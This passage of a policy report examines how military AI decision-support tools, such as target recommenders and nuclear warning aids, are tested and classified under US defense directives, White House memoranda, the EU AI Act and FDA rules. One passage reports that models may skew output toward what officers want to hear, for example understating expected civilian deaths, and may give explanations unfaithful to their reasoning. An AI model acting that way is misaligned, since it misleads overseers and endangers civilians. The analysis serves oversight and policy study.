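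The answers also depended on which country the model was advising. Across all the models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that this difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear policies. A planner using a model to predict a rival's behavior would still need to know whether the difference came from good evidence or from a stereotype in the training data.

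Neither study tested a warning tool, which would mainly judge what a sensor has detected. A deployed product would also have its own instructions, documents and restrictions, and might refuse to recommend force at all. Jensen and colleagues' main test did not let the models ask for more information or consult an ally. They also didn't give human experts the same scenarios, so their results don't show whether the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Both studies also used models older than the best now available.

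The simulations therefore can't show how likely a deployed tool is to cause a nuclear crisis. Researchers could learn more by giving officers the same crisis scenario with and without the model's advice and seeing whether their decisions change. The test should include a deadline, since Payne's results suggest that a model that seems restrained without one may not stay restrained when it has one.

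### Whether better analysis could buy time

Supporters can fairly reply that the old system produced plenty of false alarms without any language model. Agahi describes how AI could help by comparing a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or by detecting unusual readings that may indicate a broken sensor. In 2024 the defense company Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to filter out false missile tracks.

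The benefit could be substantial. Officers had to evaluate 147 possible threats in the 18 months to June 1980. If software had correctly explained 90 percent of them, officers would have had about 15 left to evaluate, or one every five weeks. Faster analysis could also give the president more time to decide. In the earlier example, if NORAD's assessment took four minutes instead of eight, the president would have 16 minutes instead of 12, provided that commanders didn't use the extra minutes for something else.

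But a record of catching false alarms is weak evidence on its own. None of the 147 detections was an attack, so a program that called everything harmless would have been right every time, and it would also have missed a real attack. Developers have to test for misses with simulated attacks and data from real test launches. Even then, an enemy could attack in a way the tests didn't include.

The June 1980 false alarms happened because a faulty chip corrupted messages after NORAD's computers had analyzed the sensor data, so better analysis would not have prevented them. Ordinary error checks and a rule about comparing two displays dealt with the problem. The military should probably use such simple measures wherever they work, since engineers can test them far more completely than a language model.

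Combining sources could even remove the protection that worked in both years, when officers recognized the false attacks because sensor data contradicted the warning on the screen. A tool that merges everything into one alert with "80 percent confidence" could hide that the radars have detected nothing. The tool should show what each sensor reports, and officers should keep a direct feed that doesn't pass through it. Agahi adds that software may correctly detect a launch without accounting for the political and military context that shows whether it is a threat.

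The best evidence would come from having warning crews work through the same recorded and simulated events with and without the tool. Testers should measure how long each crew takes to reach the right conclusion, and how often it accepts a false attack or dismisses a real one. The events should include a realistic training tape and a faulty device that inserts random twos, like those that caused NORAD's false alarms in 1979 and 1980. The Defense Innovation Unit wants developers to show large improvements in speed and accuracy over existing systems, which is a good start. But InternetUA's summary gives a maximum delay but no figures for false alarms or missed launches.

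The military could also run the tool alongside the present warning system for a year without showing its output to the crews. If possible threats arose at their average rate from January 1979 to June 1980, the trial would cover about 100 of them and give a rough estimate of how many false alarms the tool would remove. The military would still need to simulate attacks to find out how many real ones the tool would miss.

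## Weapons rules that stop short of decision support

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), already requires realistic tests for some software that helps choose targets. It applies to weapons that select their own targets or help an operator select them. It excludes anything that isn't a weapon system, and a program office can argue that a targeting assistant isn't one.

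The directive sets out when a weapon with a high degree of autonomy needs an extra formal review. According to Lawfare, a national security law site, it neither prohibits nor authorizes any particular type of weapon, though many people, including some in the department, believe that it bans certain weapons.

### What the directive demands

The Department of Defense counts a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can pick and attack targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not a model of tank.

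Both kinds of weapon must go through realistic testing, including against enemies who adapt, regardless of how the department buys them. Department policy also requires the armed services to apply MIL-STD-882E to the weapons' software and hardware, whereas an office that buys a chatbot might leave that standard out of the contract. After the initial operational tests, changes to the weapons require more testing to confirm that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

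Most autonomous weapons also need senior approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering must approve the weapon, along with the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. These officials check, among other things, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that aren't targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. An approved weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions or targets take it outside the earlier approval. The deputy secretary can waive the reviews in cases of urgent military need.

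Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these approvals. Some defensive weapons that fire under an operator's supervision, such as those that protect a base from incoming missiles, are also exempt. Patriot's automatic mode would probably qualify for this exemption.

The directive is meant to prevent "unintended engagements", meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. This definition fits a mistaken strike better than the word "mishap" in MIL-STD-882E, because nobody intended to target the children in the Minab school. The directive also lists human error and faulty interaction between people and machines as causes of failure. The department therefore already accepts that, for weapons, human involvement does not replace testing.

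### Where the coordinates go

Suppose a company sells the targeting assistant in two versions, with the same model and the same error rate. The advisory version sends a house's coordinates to an officer, who decides whether to order an artillery strike. The armed version sends them to a loitering munition, an explosive drone that can circle until it has a target. The drone then attacks without human approval.

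The armed version and its drone together form an autonomous weapon system, so the directive requires testing and two rounds of senior approval. The advisory version falls outside the directive when its output goes to a person instead of a weapon.

The company could also build the assistant into a launcher's fire-control software and let the operator choose from its list. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritizing selected targets, which is almost exactly what the assistant does.

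| Where the assistant sends the coordinates | Likely classification | Testing the directive requires | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| To an officer at a headquarters | Not a weapon system | None | None |
| To an operator, through a weapon's own software | Semi-autonomous weapon | Realistic tests and system safety work | None |
| To a munition that attacks by itself | Autonomous weapon | Realistic tests and system safety work | Twice, unless an exception or waiver applies |

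A program could therefore escape the testing requirement by moving the list from the launcher's screen to one at headquarters. The exact boundary depends on how much equipment counts as part of a weapon system, a term the directive leaves to the department's dictionary. Maven is a hard case because it can send the fire order automatically once a person approves the target, so someone could argue that Maven and the guns form a single semi-autonomous system. The department has revealed little about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't easily tell where it sets the boundary.

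The officer's approval may still justify lighter rules for the advisory version. If 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, the armed version attacks all 50 wrong targets. An officer who catches 80 percent of the errors would let 10 through, and one who catches 10 percent would let 45 through. With the second officer, the advisory version is nearly as dangerous as the armed one, but the directive doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors the officer catches.

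Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, warn that a decision-support system can become an autonomous weapon if its users passively approve what it recommends. In their report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, they use the Patriot missile system to show that how a system is classified can depend more on settings and orders than on the machine. They also describe experimental programs that connect decision-support software to fire-control systems, so that the software automatically cues a weapon for the user. Adding a data link could therefore move a product from one row of the table to another.

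### A proposal to extend the directive

Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that decision-support systems have escaped scrutiny because of a "flawed presumption" that they preserve human judgment by shaping the use of force rather than carrying it out. Their memo lists ways the software could mislead the person formally in charge. An enemy could feed it false sensor data. Developers could accidentally reward it for choosing targets that are easy to confirm over ones that matter more. Its output could also be skewed toward what officers want to hear, for example by understating expected civilian deaths when an accurate figure would complicate the mission. Researchers have seen such failures in experiments with frontier models, though the memo gives no case of one causing a mistaken strike.

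They want the department to add four requirements for decision support to Directive 3000.09:

- a named person in the chain of command is accountable for each engagement that involves AI target generation;
- operators carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the targeting cycle;
- the software keeps logs and a readable record of the model's reasoning;
- lawyers review the software as a "means or method of warfare".

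These requirements would help investigators after a bad strike, and repeated review could catch errors if each reviewer had different information. But none of the four requires a program to measure its assistant's error rate before using it. A readable record of reasoning could make a false nomination more persuasive if the model's explanation doesn't match how it reached its answer. Rosen and Anderson-Samways therefore also want purchasing rules that require faithful explanations and disclosure of their limits.

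In a separate recommendation, the memo calls for the department to spend more on evaluating AI that contributes to decisions to use force, even before the standard assessment framework that Congress ordered is ready. Testers would evaluate the software in simulated "military ranges", with time pressure and situations that could escalate. For the targeting assistant, they might plant false reports in its files and check whether it still follows the commander's instructions. The memo doesn't set a maximum error rate, so the department would have to choose one.

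### Whether targeting doctrine is enough

An opponent of extending the directive to decision support can point out that much of it makes sense only for weapons. For example, it requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that commanders intend, or else stop and ask for more input. That rule doesn't fit software that produces a ranked list, because the software doesn't carry out engagements.

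Senior approval would also work poorly for software that changes quickly. If the department adopts new frontier models within 30 days of release, each one could change the assistant's algorithms enough to need a new review. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials would have to review each of these changes, and they might start approving them without looking closely.

Targeting doctrine already governs the people who use the software's advice. A commander has the same duty to verify a target whether software or a junior analyst nominates it, and lawyers and collateral-damage analysts can stop the strike in either case. Junior analysts do not undergo weapons testing, so a separate rule for software might only duplicate work. This argument is most convincing when the software is one of several sources and staff have time to compare them.

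Doctrine requires checks, but a commander can't learn from it whether the staff can do them. Officers had a duty to verify their targets before the Minab strike, and an outdated record still got through. Commanders learn over years which analysts are careful, but they may not have that long to learn how reliable a model is, because a supplier can replace it in a month.

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) adds a legal objection. The laws of war require attackers to take all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends partly on the time available. The paper argues that a military can't choose a method that leaves too little time for verification and then use the lack of time as an excuse. If this is right, a commander can't defend a 72-second review by pointing to the speed of the software. The objection is weaker when the enemy causes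 the time pressure, as when a mobile launcher is about to fire.

The department could meet most of the practical objections by treating target recommenders like semi-autonomous weapons, which need realistic testing but not senior approval. The rule could apply only to functions that nominate, rank or describe targets, and leave out provisions about stopping an engagement. A new model would then have to go through the safety tests again, but wouldn't need approval from three senior officials. This would be a small extension of the semi-autonomous category, which already includes software that shows targets to an operator.

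One of the department's ethical principles for AI, adopted in 2020, calls for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing within those uses throughout its life. Such testing would suit the assistant well, but the principle makes no one responsible for running the tests or blocking a product that fails. Officials have also acknowledged that projects don't always closely follow the department's guidelines.

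### The revision ordered in June 2026

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the department 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and required annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the department has issued a new text, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to what the rules require.

An update to the directive could narrow the gap or weaken the existing rules. Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on June 12 about the risks a rapid rewrite could pose to US troops and allies. He asked how the department would reduce the danger if the new version sped up fielding, compressed testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgment. If the department cut the tests for weapons, extending the directive to decision support would achieve less.

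The order also revived an argument about definitions. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a fierce dispute in Washington over whether the government has adequate safeguards for bombing with AI. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) favors updating the existing definitions rather than replacing them.

Bondar and Mande propose a broader definition of an autonomous weapon in *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. They argue that officials still picture a drone or missile, while the lethal decision increasingly happens in the software that directs many drones at once. Their definition would cover any agent that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or runs as software that commands one.

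This would bring some command software under the directive, but probably not the advisory version of the assistant, because an officer intervenes. Bondar and Mande also write that the directive would cover any military agent "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction". Read literally, that would include the assistant, since its ranking can lead to a strike. If the department adopted their definition without the broader statement, the officer's approval would still exempt the assistant from testing.

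Bondar and Mande also have a different aim from Rosen and Anderson-Samways. They want the United States to field this software faster, partly because they think Russia is learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine. They still want mature evaluation of how the software behaves and where it fails, and they recommend starting in training exercises. A department that wants to field the software quickly could therefore support this kind of testing without accepting that decision support needs stricter rules.

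### Is a target recommender a means or method of warfare?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. However, Directive 3000.09 requires legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so US lawyers still examine the armed version of the assistant.

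A list of buildings is plainly not a "weapon", but "means" and "method" are broader terms. According to Blanchard and Bruun, the International Committee of the Red Cross argues that decision-support software is a means of warfare when it is part of a weapon platform, and a method of warfare when it influences how a military uses its weapons. On this reading, the assistant needs a review even if it runs on an ordinary laptop, because its ranking influences where the shells land.

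The purpose of legal review supports the Red Cross's position. Attackers must be able to anticipate the effects of what they use, and Human Rights Watch describes legal review as one important way to learn this before a war. Software that selects which 1,000 buildings a staff considers may affect civilians more than a new fuse on an existing bomb would. *Testing the Limits*, an August 2026 article by Shoker and Dorsey on the international law blog Opinio Juris, similarly argues that the law should examine the decision-making arrangements that guide weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

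There are several arguments against requiring a weapons review for the software. In ordinary usage, a method of warfare is a way of fighting, such as a siege, while sorting reports about buildings looks more like intelligence work. If influencing the use of weapons were enough to require a review, a weather forecast might need one too. A lawyer can assess whether a bomb is inherently indiscriminate, but whether a target list leads to an unlawful attack depends largely on what the officer does with it.

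Reviewers could exclude a forecast because it doesn't determine the target. They could also account for the officer's role by approving the assistant with conditions, such as requiring an analyst to open the original reports before anyone approves a strike. The Red Cross's claim about software inside a weapon platform is stronger than its claim about methods, but the claim about methods makes good sense for software that nominates targets.

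States agree that decision-support systems must comply with international law. But Blanchard and Bruun report that neither states nor experts have systematically addressed whether Article 36's review requirement covers these systems, and that the status of components such as critical software is especially unclear. A government can therefore avoid reviewing its targeting software by deciding that Article 36 doesn't require it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose making the review mandatory under US policy, which would remove that choice for the Pentagon.

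A legal review also can't replace a technical test. Lawyers who don't know how often the assistant nominates a civilian house as a target can only assess its intended use. Human Rights Watch argues that, in current practice, legal reviews lack adequate information when adoption outpaces testing.

### What each proposal would test

The international proposals differ in how much they would demand before a military uses the assistant.

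| Proposal | What would change | Testing for the targeting assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Blanchard and Bruun | States would choose where to negotiate about decision support | No specific test |
| Shoker and Dorsey | States would have to prove before deployment that the system can comply with the law | Trials of the model, data, screens, staff and command structure together, with independent oversight |
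| Human Rights Watch | States would stop basing targeting decisions on AI until safeguards exist | Tests of predictability and reliability, following practices that states develop together |

Blanchard and Bruun mainly discuss where governments should negotiate. States could add decision support to the UN talks on autonomous weapons, which would draw on a decade of expertise, but those talks have mostly avoided rules specific to AI. A separate process could cover more uses, but it would take time to set up and might produce rules that contradict existing ones. A third option is to address decision support only within broader talks on military AI, which would be flexible but probably yield vague commitments.

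They set no test, but their analysis suggests that one should vary the factors they identify as affecting the risk, which are the environment, the software's connections to other equipment, and the arrangements for authorizing its use. Testers could run the assistant on files from an empty desert and a crowded city, with and without a link to a launcher, and with one reviewer or three. A good result in the desert with three reviewers would be weak evidence that the assistant would perform well in the city with one reviewer.

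Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, and Dorsey, who teaches international law at Utrecht University, ask for the most relevant evidence. They argue that AI companies' safety tests don't cover international law or military decision support, and that the tests reveal little about how officers behave under pressure. A model can do well on a fixed set of questions and still mislead a staff that has seconds to judge each of thousands of outputs.

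A trial of the whole system could take fairly little staff time. If one nomination in ten contained a planted error, a unit would need 3,000 nominations to face 300 errors. A cell of 20 people could review them in three hours at 72 seconds each, or in 75 hours at half an hour each. Preparing 3,000 realistic files would probably take more work than reviewing them, but other units could reuse the files as long as nobody had seen the answers.

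Shoker and Dorsey also warn against treating saved time as proof of safety. The Department of Defense has reported work on a map layer of civilian surroundings for Maven and an AI assistant called AskSage. It said such tools cut the time needed to validate information about those surroundings by 97 percent in one Army exercise. A one-hour check would then take less than two minutes, which could let staff examine many sites they now skip. But the figure doesn't show how many schools or clinics the check missed. Fewer specialists are left to look for such omissions, because in 2025 the department cut the staff of its Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from roughly 40 people to nine.

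The proposal puts the burden of proof on states, which is reasonable because outsiders can't inspect classified files. But it doesn't specify a passing score or who would appoint the independent overseers, so a military could satisfy the wording with a friendly auditor and an easy test. To prevent that, a legislature could set the allowable failure rate in advance and let the auditor choose the planted errors.

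Human Rights Watch goes furthest. In a June 2026 briefing for UN discussions in Geneva, it joined the campaign Stop Killer Robots in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". Before lifting it, states would have to ensure that the systems are predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable, don't use unreliable data, and work at a speed people can follow. Human Rights Watch also wants states to develop common practices for testing and legal review. It cautions that data from one war may be unsuitable for testing software meant for another.

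A moratorium would prevent errors while researchers do this work, but it would also take away tools that might save civilians, such as software that compares a target with recent images. States could exempt software that can only remove targets from a list. That software would still need testing, because officers may check less carefully if they think it has already looked for schools.

The phrase "as the basis for" could also revive the dispute over the decision-support label, because a military could claim that the officer's judgment is the basis for a strike and the assistant's ranking is only background. A clearer rule would apply whenever AI nominates, ranks or describes a target that a person later approves. Governments would need a measurable condition for ending the moratorium, since "reliable" could mean one missed error in ten or one in 10,000.

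## Risk tiers and how each treats software that only advises

A risk tier is a class of uses that a law or policy subjects to the same set of duties. Directive 3000.09 sorts software mainly by whether it is part of a weapon. Most governments that regulate AI instead sort it by use, and add duties for uses that can do serious harm. The targeting assistant's tier depends largely on how the rule treats output that a person has to approve.

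The United States had a tiered scheme for national security, which President Trump has replaced, and it has another for civilian agencies. The EU AI Act and US medical-device law don't govern targeting, but they are useful comparisons because legislators and regulators considered advisory software when writing them.

### The 2024 national security framework

The Biden administration's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued in October 2024, covered AI in national security systems, such as classified intelligence networks. It classed AI as "high-impact" if its output served as "a principal basis for a decision or action" that could create significant risks to safety, human rights or certain other interests. Agencies also had to presume that a use was high-impact if it controlled or significantly influenced any listed activity. An officer's approval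 didn't remove a use from this tier, because human oversight was one of the tier's requirements.

The list did not include choosing targets. The closest entry covered classifying someone as a suspected terrorist or "other national security threat" to inform decisions that could affect their safety. That entry would cover an assistant that nominates a house because a militia commander lives there, but not one that nominates a building as a barracks, because the second assistant classifies a place rather than a person. The false record behind the Minab strike also classified a place. In such a case, an office would have to apply the general definition, and it could argue that the assistant's nominations were only a minor basis for the officer's decision.

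The strictest wording for advisory software was among the prohibited uses. Agencies could not use AI to estimate collateral damage before a strike, including "identifying the presence of noncombatants", without "rigorous testing and assurance" and oversight by trained staff. Although it was listed as a prohibition, this was in effect a condition, and it clearly required safety assurance for software that only advises.

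The provision could also have made civilians less safe. It required the agency to rigorously test the assistant's estimates of how many civilians were in each house, but it didn't apply if the assistant ranked the houses without looking for civilians. A program that was short of time could have complied by removing the estimates, the feature most likely to save civilians' lives. Removing them would have done little harm only if staff had time to look for civilians themselves.

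For high-impact uses, an agency had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives, check the data and test the system in a realistic context. Where feasible, someone independent of the developers had to evaluate the system. The agency also had to train operators on how the system was likely to fail, and work to reduce automation bias. If the benefits didn't meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, the agency could not use the AI. But the White House set no maximum error rate, so each agency decided what level of performance was acceptable.

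An agency's chief AI officer could waive any of these practices for up to a year at a time if the practice would be an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A headquarters at war could probably have made that case easily. The officer still had to give written reasons and tell the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Department of Defense also had to publish the number of waivers each year.

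The White House set a lower threshold for decisions about the government's own staff. AI that helped to decide a soldier's promotion needed the same practices, and some extra ones, if its output was "a significant basis" for the decision, whereas the general definition required "a principal basis". Some of the extra protections, such as notice and a chance to appeal, can't work for people on a target list, but that doesn't explain why the threshold for testing should be lower for promotions than for strikes.

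### What replaced the framework

President Trump rescinded the memorandum behind the framework and its "associated guidance" in the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (NSPM-11, 2026). He blamed earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed adoption. The new memorandum has no high-impact tier.

NSPM-11's assurance pillar covers more than the old tier did in one respect. Agencies must assure that "all AI technologies adopted" are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and must test and evaluate them, with no exemption for advisory software. But the same requirement applies to a news summarizer and a targeting assistant, and it doesn't specify how much more testing the targeting assistant needs. NSPM-11 defines reliability as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions", so someone still has to decide what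 performance to require.

The memorandum assigns several officials to write policies and test methods. Congress had already ordered assessments in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), part of the annual defense authorization act.

| Duty | Who holds it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Write a policy for governing AI in national security systems (NSPM-11) | The Committee on National Security Systems and the White House budget director | September 3, 2026 |
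| Write a strategy for AI risk management and assurance (NSPM-11) | The director of national intelligence, the defense secretary and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) | October 3, 2026 |
| Submit standard methods for testing and evaluation (NSPM-11) | The defense secretary, through the NSA director, and the director of national intelligence | October 3, 2026 |
| Complete a framework for assessing AI models (section 1533) | A Pentagon team led by the chief digital and AI officer | June 1, 2027 |
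| Assess all major AI systems (section 1533) | The defense secretary | January 1, 2028 |

Kane and Chaudhry are therefore only partly right that the June memorandum made no office responsible for assurance. Trump named officials to write the methods, but no office has the job of applying them to a particular product before staff use it. The NSA's involvement may also lead the work to favor security over accuracy. The officials may classify the methods, which would prevent outsiders from judging them.

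One provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This could help testers, who would then know when to repeat their work.

The accountability pillar makes commanders responsible for protecting free speech, privacy and civil liberties, mainly those of Americans. It creates no duty toward foreign civilians whose house the assistant suggests as a target. Their protection depends on the laws of war, other department rules and any testing done under the assurance pillar.

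### The assessments Congress ordered

Under section 1533, the Pentagon team must set levels of assessment according to "ultimate use case-based risk". This wording suits advisory software well. Software that translates a phone call would need the level of assessment appropriate to a strike if the translation ended up in a target file. The team must also create a process for reviewing and approving individual uses, including military ones. Because these duties are in a statute, the department's Barrier Removal Board can't waive them.

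The required assessments cover only "major" systems. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year, support the department's operations or other functions, and be tied to an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. Maven, with more than 100,000 users, should easily qualify. An assistant built for one 20-person targeting cell would not, although it could affect far more lives than a budgeting tool with 10,000 users.

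A user threshold keeps testers from spending time on hundreds of small projects. Congress could keep it for office software and drop it for any tool that nominates, ranks or describes targets. Lawfare reports that Congress separately ordered intelligence agencies to set risk-based testing standards for common uses of AI. Those standards might cover an assistant that one of the agencies runs.

The deadline is a bigger weakness, because the department could finish its first assessments 22 months after the opening strikes on Iran and still meet it. By then, it would have replaced the model behind the assistant several times if it kept adopting frontier models within 30 days of release.

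### Whether the output is a principal basis

Office of Management and Budget memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), sets the rule for civilian agencies and for much of the Pentagon's office software. It classifies AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety.

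Under Vought's memo, a use of AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so calling software "decision support" isn't enough to exempt it. Vought writes that AI can create risks even when it "merely informs" a decision. Agencies must presume that certain uses are high-impact, including "kinetic or non-kinetic measures for attack" that could seriously injure people. But under a footnote, AI can contribute to a decision in one of these categories without being high-impact, as long as its output isn't a principal basis for that decision.

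Whether the targeting assistant's list is a principal basis for the decision would depend on how the officer works. If the officer has 72 seconds and only the model's summary, the list is almost the whole basis. If the officer reads the original reports for half an hour and often rejects the model's first choice, the answer is debatable. An office could test this by giving similar groups of officers the same files with the targets ranked in different orders. If their choices followed the ranking, the list would clearly be a principal basis.

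Vought doesn't require such an experiment, so an official can base the decision on how staff are supposed to work. Under the test, one could also argue that a program with careful reviewers belongs outside the high-impact tier, where the training and monitoring that help keep them careful would no longer be required.

The memo requires agencies to presume that translation is high-impact when it serves "an interaction that directly informs an agency decision or action". That wording fits an interview conducted through translation software better than a search of intercepted calls, but the reasoning applies to both, as the mistranslated word for "payment" in Gaza shows.

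None of this applies to the targeting assistant, because M-25-21 excludes AI in national security systems. For those systems, Vought refers agencies to the Pentagon's own guidelines and to Directive 3000.09. But promotion decisions are on the memo's list, so a language model that summarizes service records for a promotion board may need testing before use, an impact assessment and an independent review. Those requirements no longer apply if the department moves the same model to a classified targeting network.

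The 2024 framework partly filled that gap until June. The policy that was due in September could fill it again, since NSPM-11 told officials to make it as consistent with M-25-21 as is appropriate. If officials copied M-25-21's principal-basis test, the same dispute over what counts as a principal basis would arise under the new policy.

### Preparatory work under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI that is exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, so the targeting assistant needs no risk tier, whatever it does. If a company sold a version to the police, for example to search intercepted calls and rank ten suspects' addresses for a raid, it would have to comply with the Act for that version.

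The Act lists high-risk uses in eight areas, including profiling people during a criminal investigation. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, states that human involvement has "no effect" on whether a system's purpose is on the list. A provider (the company that develops or supplies the system) can't make it low-risk "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". As in the American schemes, human oversight is a duty that comes with the tier.

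A listed system can still fall outside the tier if it poses no significant risk, including by "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The European Commission's online copy of *Article 6* gives four ways to qualify: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already completed, detecting patterns in past decisions without replacing the human assessment, or doing preparatory work for an assessment. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) notes that the draft guidelines call for reading all four narrowly.

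The police assistant couldn't use any of them, because a system that profiles people is always high-risk. Even a version that ranked only warehouses would have trouble qualifying, since officers would search the top-ranked ones first.

Preparatory work is harder to classify. The Act's preamble lists indexing files, searching them and translating documents as examples, because such tasks should have very little effect on the assessment that follows. The Gaza mistranslation shows that this assumption can be wrong. The European Commission's draft guidelines limit the exemption to functions that are genuinely separable and don't feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. They also treat several AI systems as one if their joint output influences a decision. A vendor therefore couldn't split the police assistant into a translator, a summarizer and a ranker, then claim that the first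 two were harmless.

Providers assess their own systems first and can declare them not high-risk, according to the law firm Freshfields, but they must document the assessment and register the system. Classification also depends on the provider's intended purpose. If a company sells a general document assistant and police start using it to rank suspects, the force may take over the provider's duties. The company must then share what it knows about the system's faults, unless it had clearly specified that the product must not be turned into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of sale could therefore deprive the police of information they need.

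Few of these duties apply yet. Those for listed uses were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved the date to December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. Those for AI in regulated products such as machinery start on August 2, 2028, under the current version of the European Union's *Article 6*.

The same amendments, in the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed how the Act treats assistance features in those products. AI that only helps users with matters unrelated to safety isn't a safety component, but AI whose failure "would endanger health and safety" is one, even if its maker sells it as a convenience. This test is very close to the critics' rule for military software.

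### Medical software that a doctor can check

Since 2016, US law has exempted some clinical decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency applies four conditions:

- the software doesn't analyze medical images or signals, such as a scan or a heart trace;
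- it displays or analyzes medical information, such as a diagnosis or a test result;
- it supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace or direct their judgment;
- it lets the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

Software that fails any of these is a device. The FDA can then require its developer to obtain clearance or approval before selling it.

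The FDA recommends that developers meet the last condition by identifying the data behind each recommendation and describing in plain language how they validated the software. The output should also show the doctor what is missing or unexpected in the patient's data. For the targeting assistant, the equivalent would be a warning that nobody has photographed the house since the war began.

Software for urgent decisions fails the last condition, because the professional probably won't have time to review the basis for its recommendation. The FDA also warns that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. For example, the agency doesn't intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking history and similar facts, but if the software predicts an event in the next 24 hours, the FDA regulates it as a device. Covington's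 *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency still hasn't defined when a decision is "time-critical".

The assistant would meet some of these conditions by analogy. A written report on a satellite image resembles a radiologist's written findings, which exempt software may summarize, but a tool that interpreted the image itself would be a device. The FDA also accepts a prioritized list of options as support for a decision. Whether the assistant met the remaining conditions would depend on how much time the officer had. An assistant for deliberate air planning, with the original reports attached, might qualify for the exemption, but one for a cell that makes a decision every 72 seconds would not.

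The FDA treats urgency as a reason for more regulation, while US military rules have tended to require less, since officials can waive weapons reviews for urgent military need. Both positions are understandable. An untested tool may be better than none when missiles are already in the air, but patients also die from delay, and the FDA still applies the extra scrutiny before the emergency. A military could likewise test its fastest targeting tools first, in peacetime.

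The comparison with medicine is limited because a doctor works for the patient's benefit and can usually ask for consent. Enemies also try to deceive military software, but that difference is a reason for more testing. The medical exemption has a weakness too, because it depends on what the developer intends doctors to be able to review. Software could display every source while doctors approved its advice in five seconds, and the FDA says only that developers may need usability testing in some cases. Once software qualifies for the exemption, the agency doesn't check its accuracy as a device.

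### One assistant, three ways of using it

The table applies the three surviving tests to the same assistant, as if each one governed targeting.

| How staff use the assistant | Principal basis (US civilian rule) | Material influence (EU AI Act) | Independent review (US medical-device law) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An officer approves its ranked list in 72 seconds | High-impact | High-risk | Not exempt |
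| An officer spends half an hour on each nomination, with the original reports | Debatable | High-risk | Probably exempt |
| It translates written messages, and another program ranks the targets | Debatable | High-risk as part of the combined system | Not exempt if the officer can't read the original language |

Under all three tests, the software that advises the hurried officer falls in the stricter class. Human approval doesn't count as a safeguard under any of them, even though this is the case where supporters of the decision-support label most need it to.

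The EU and medical approaches differ in how they treat an officer's careful review of the software's output. The EU approach is hard to evade but gives a program no reward for better review. The medical approach rewards better review but doesn't measure whether the review happens. A department could combine the two by keeping every target recommender in the top tier and letting a program do less testing within that tier once it has shown that its reviewers catch planted errors. Under MIL-STD-882E, independent safeguards already lower the required level of rigor in a similar way.

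### What tiers save

Suppose the Department of Defense has 1,000 uses of language models, and 50 of them influence decisions to use force. Assessing all 1,000 for 500 hours each would take about 250 staff-years. Screening each use for an hour and fully assessing only the 50 would take about 13 staff-years. Without tiers, the department would probably give every use a shallow check, with a targeting assistant getting the same scrutiny as a tool that drafts meeting notes.

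With tiers, companies also know before they bid what evidence they will need. EU lawmakers had a similar aim when they narrowed the definition of a safety component. In the preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they said the old wording risked putting more systems in the high-risk tier than the danger justified.

Most uses are harmless in most organizations, which is a strong argument for having tiers, but not for putting everything called decision support in a light tier.

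### Who chooses the tier

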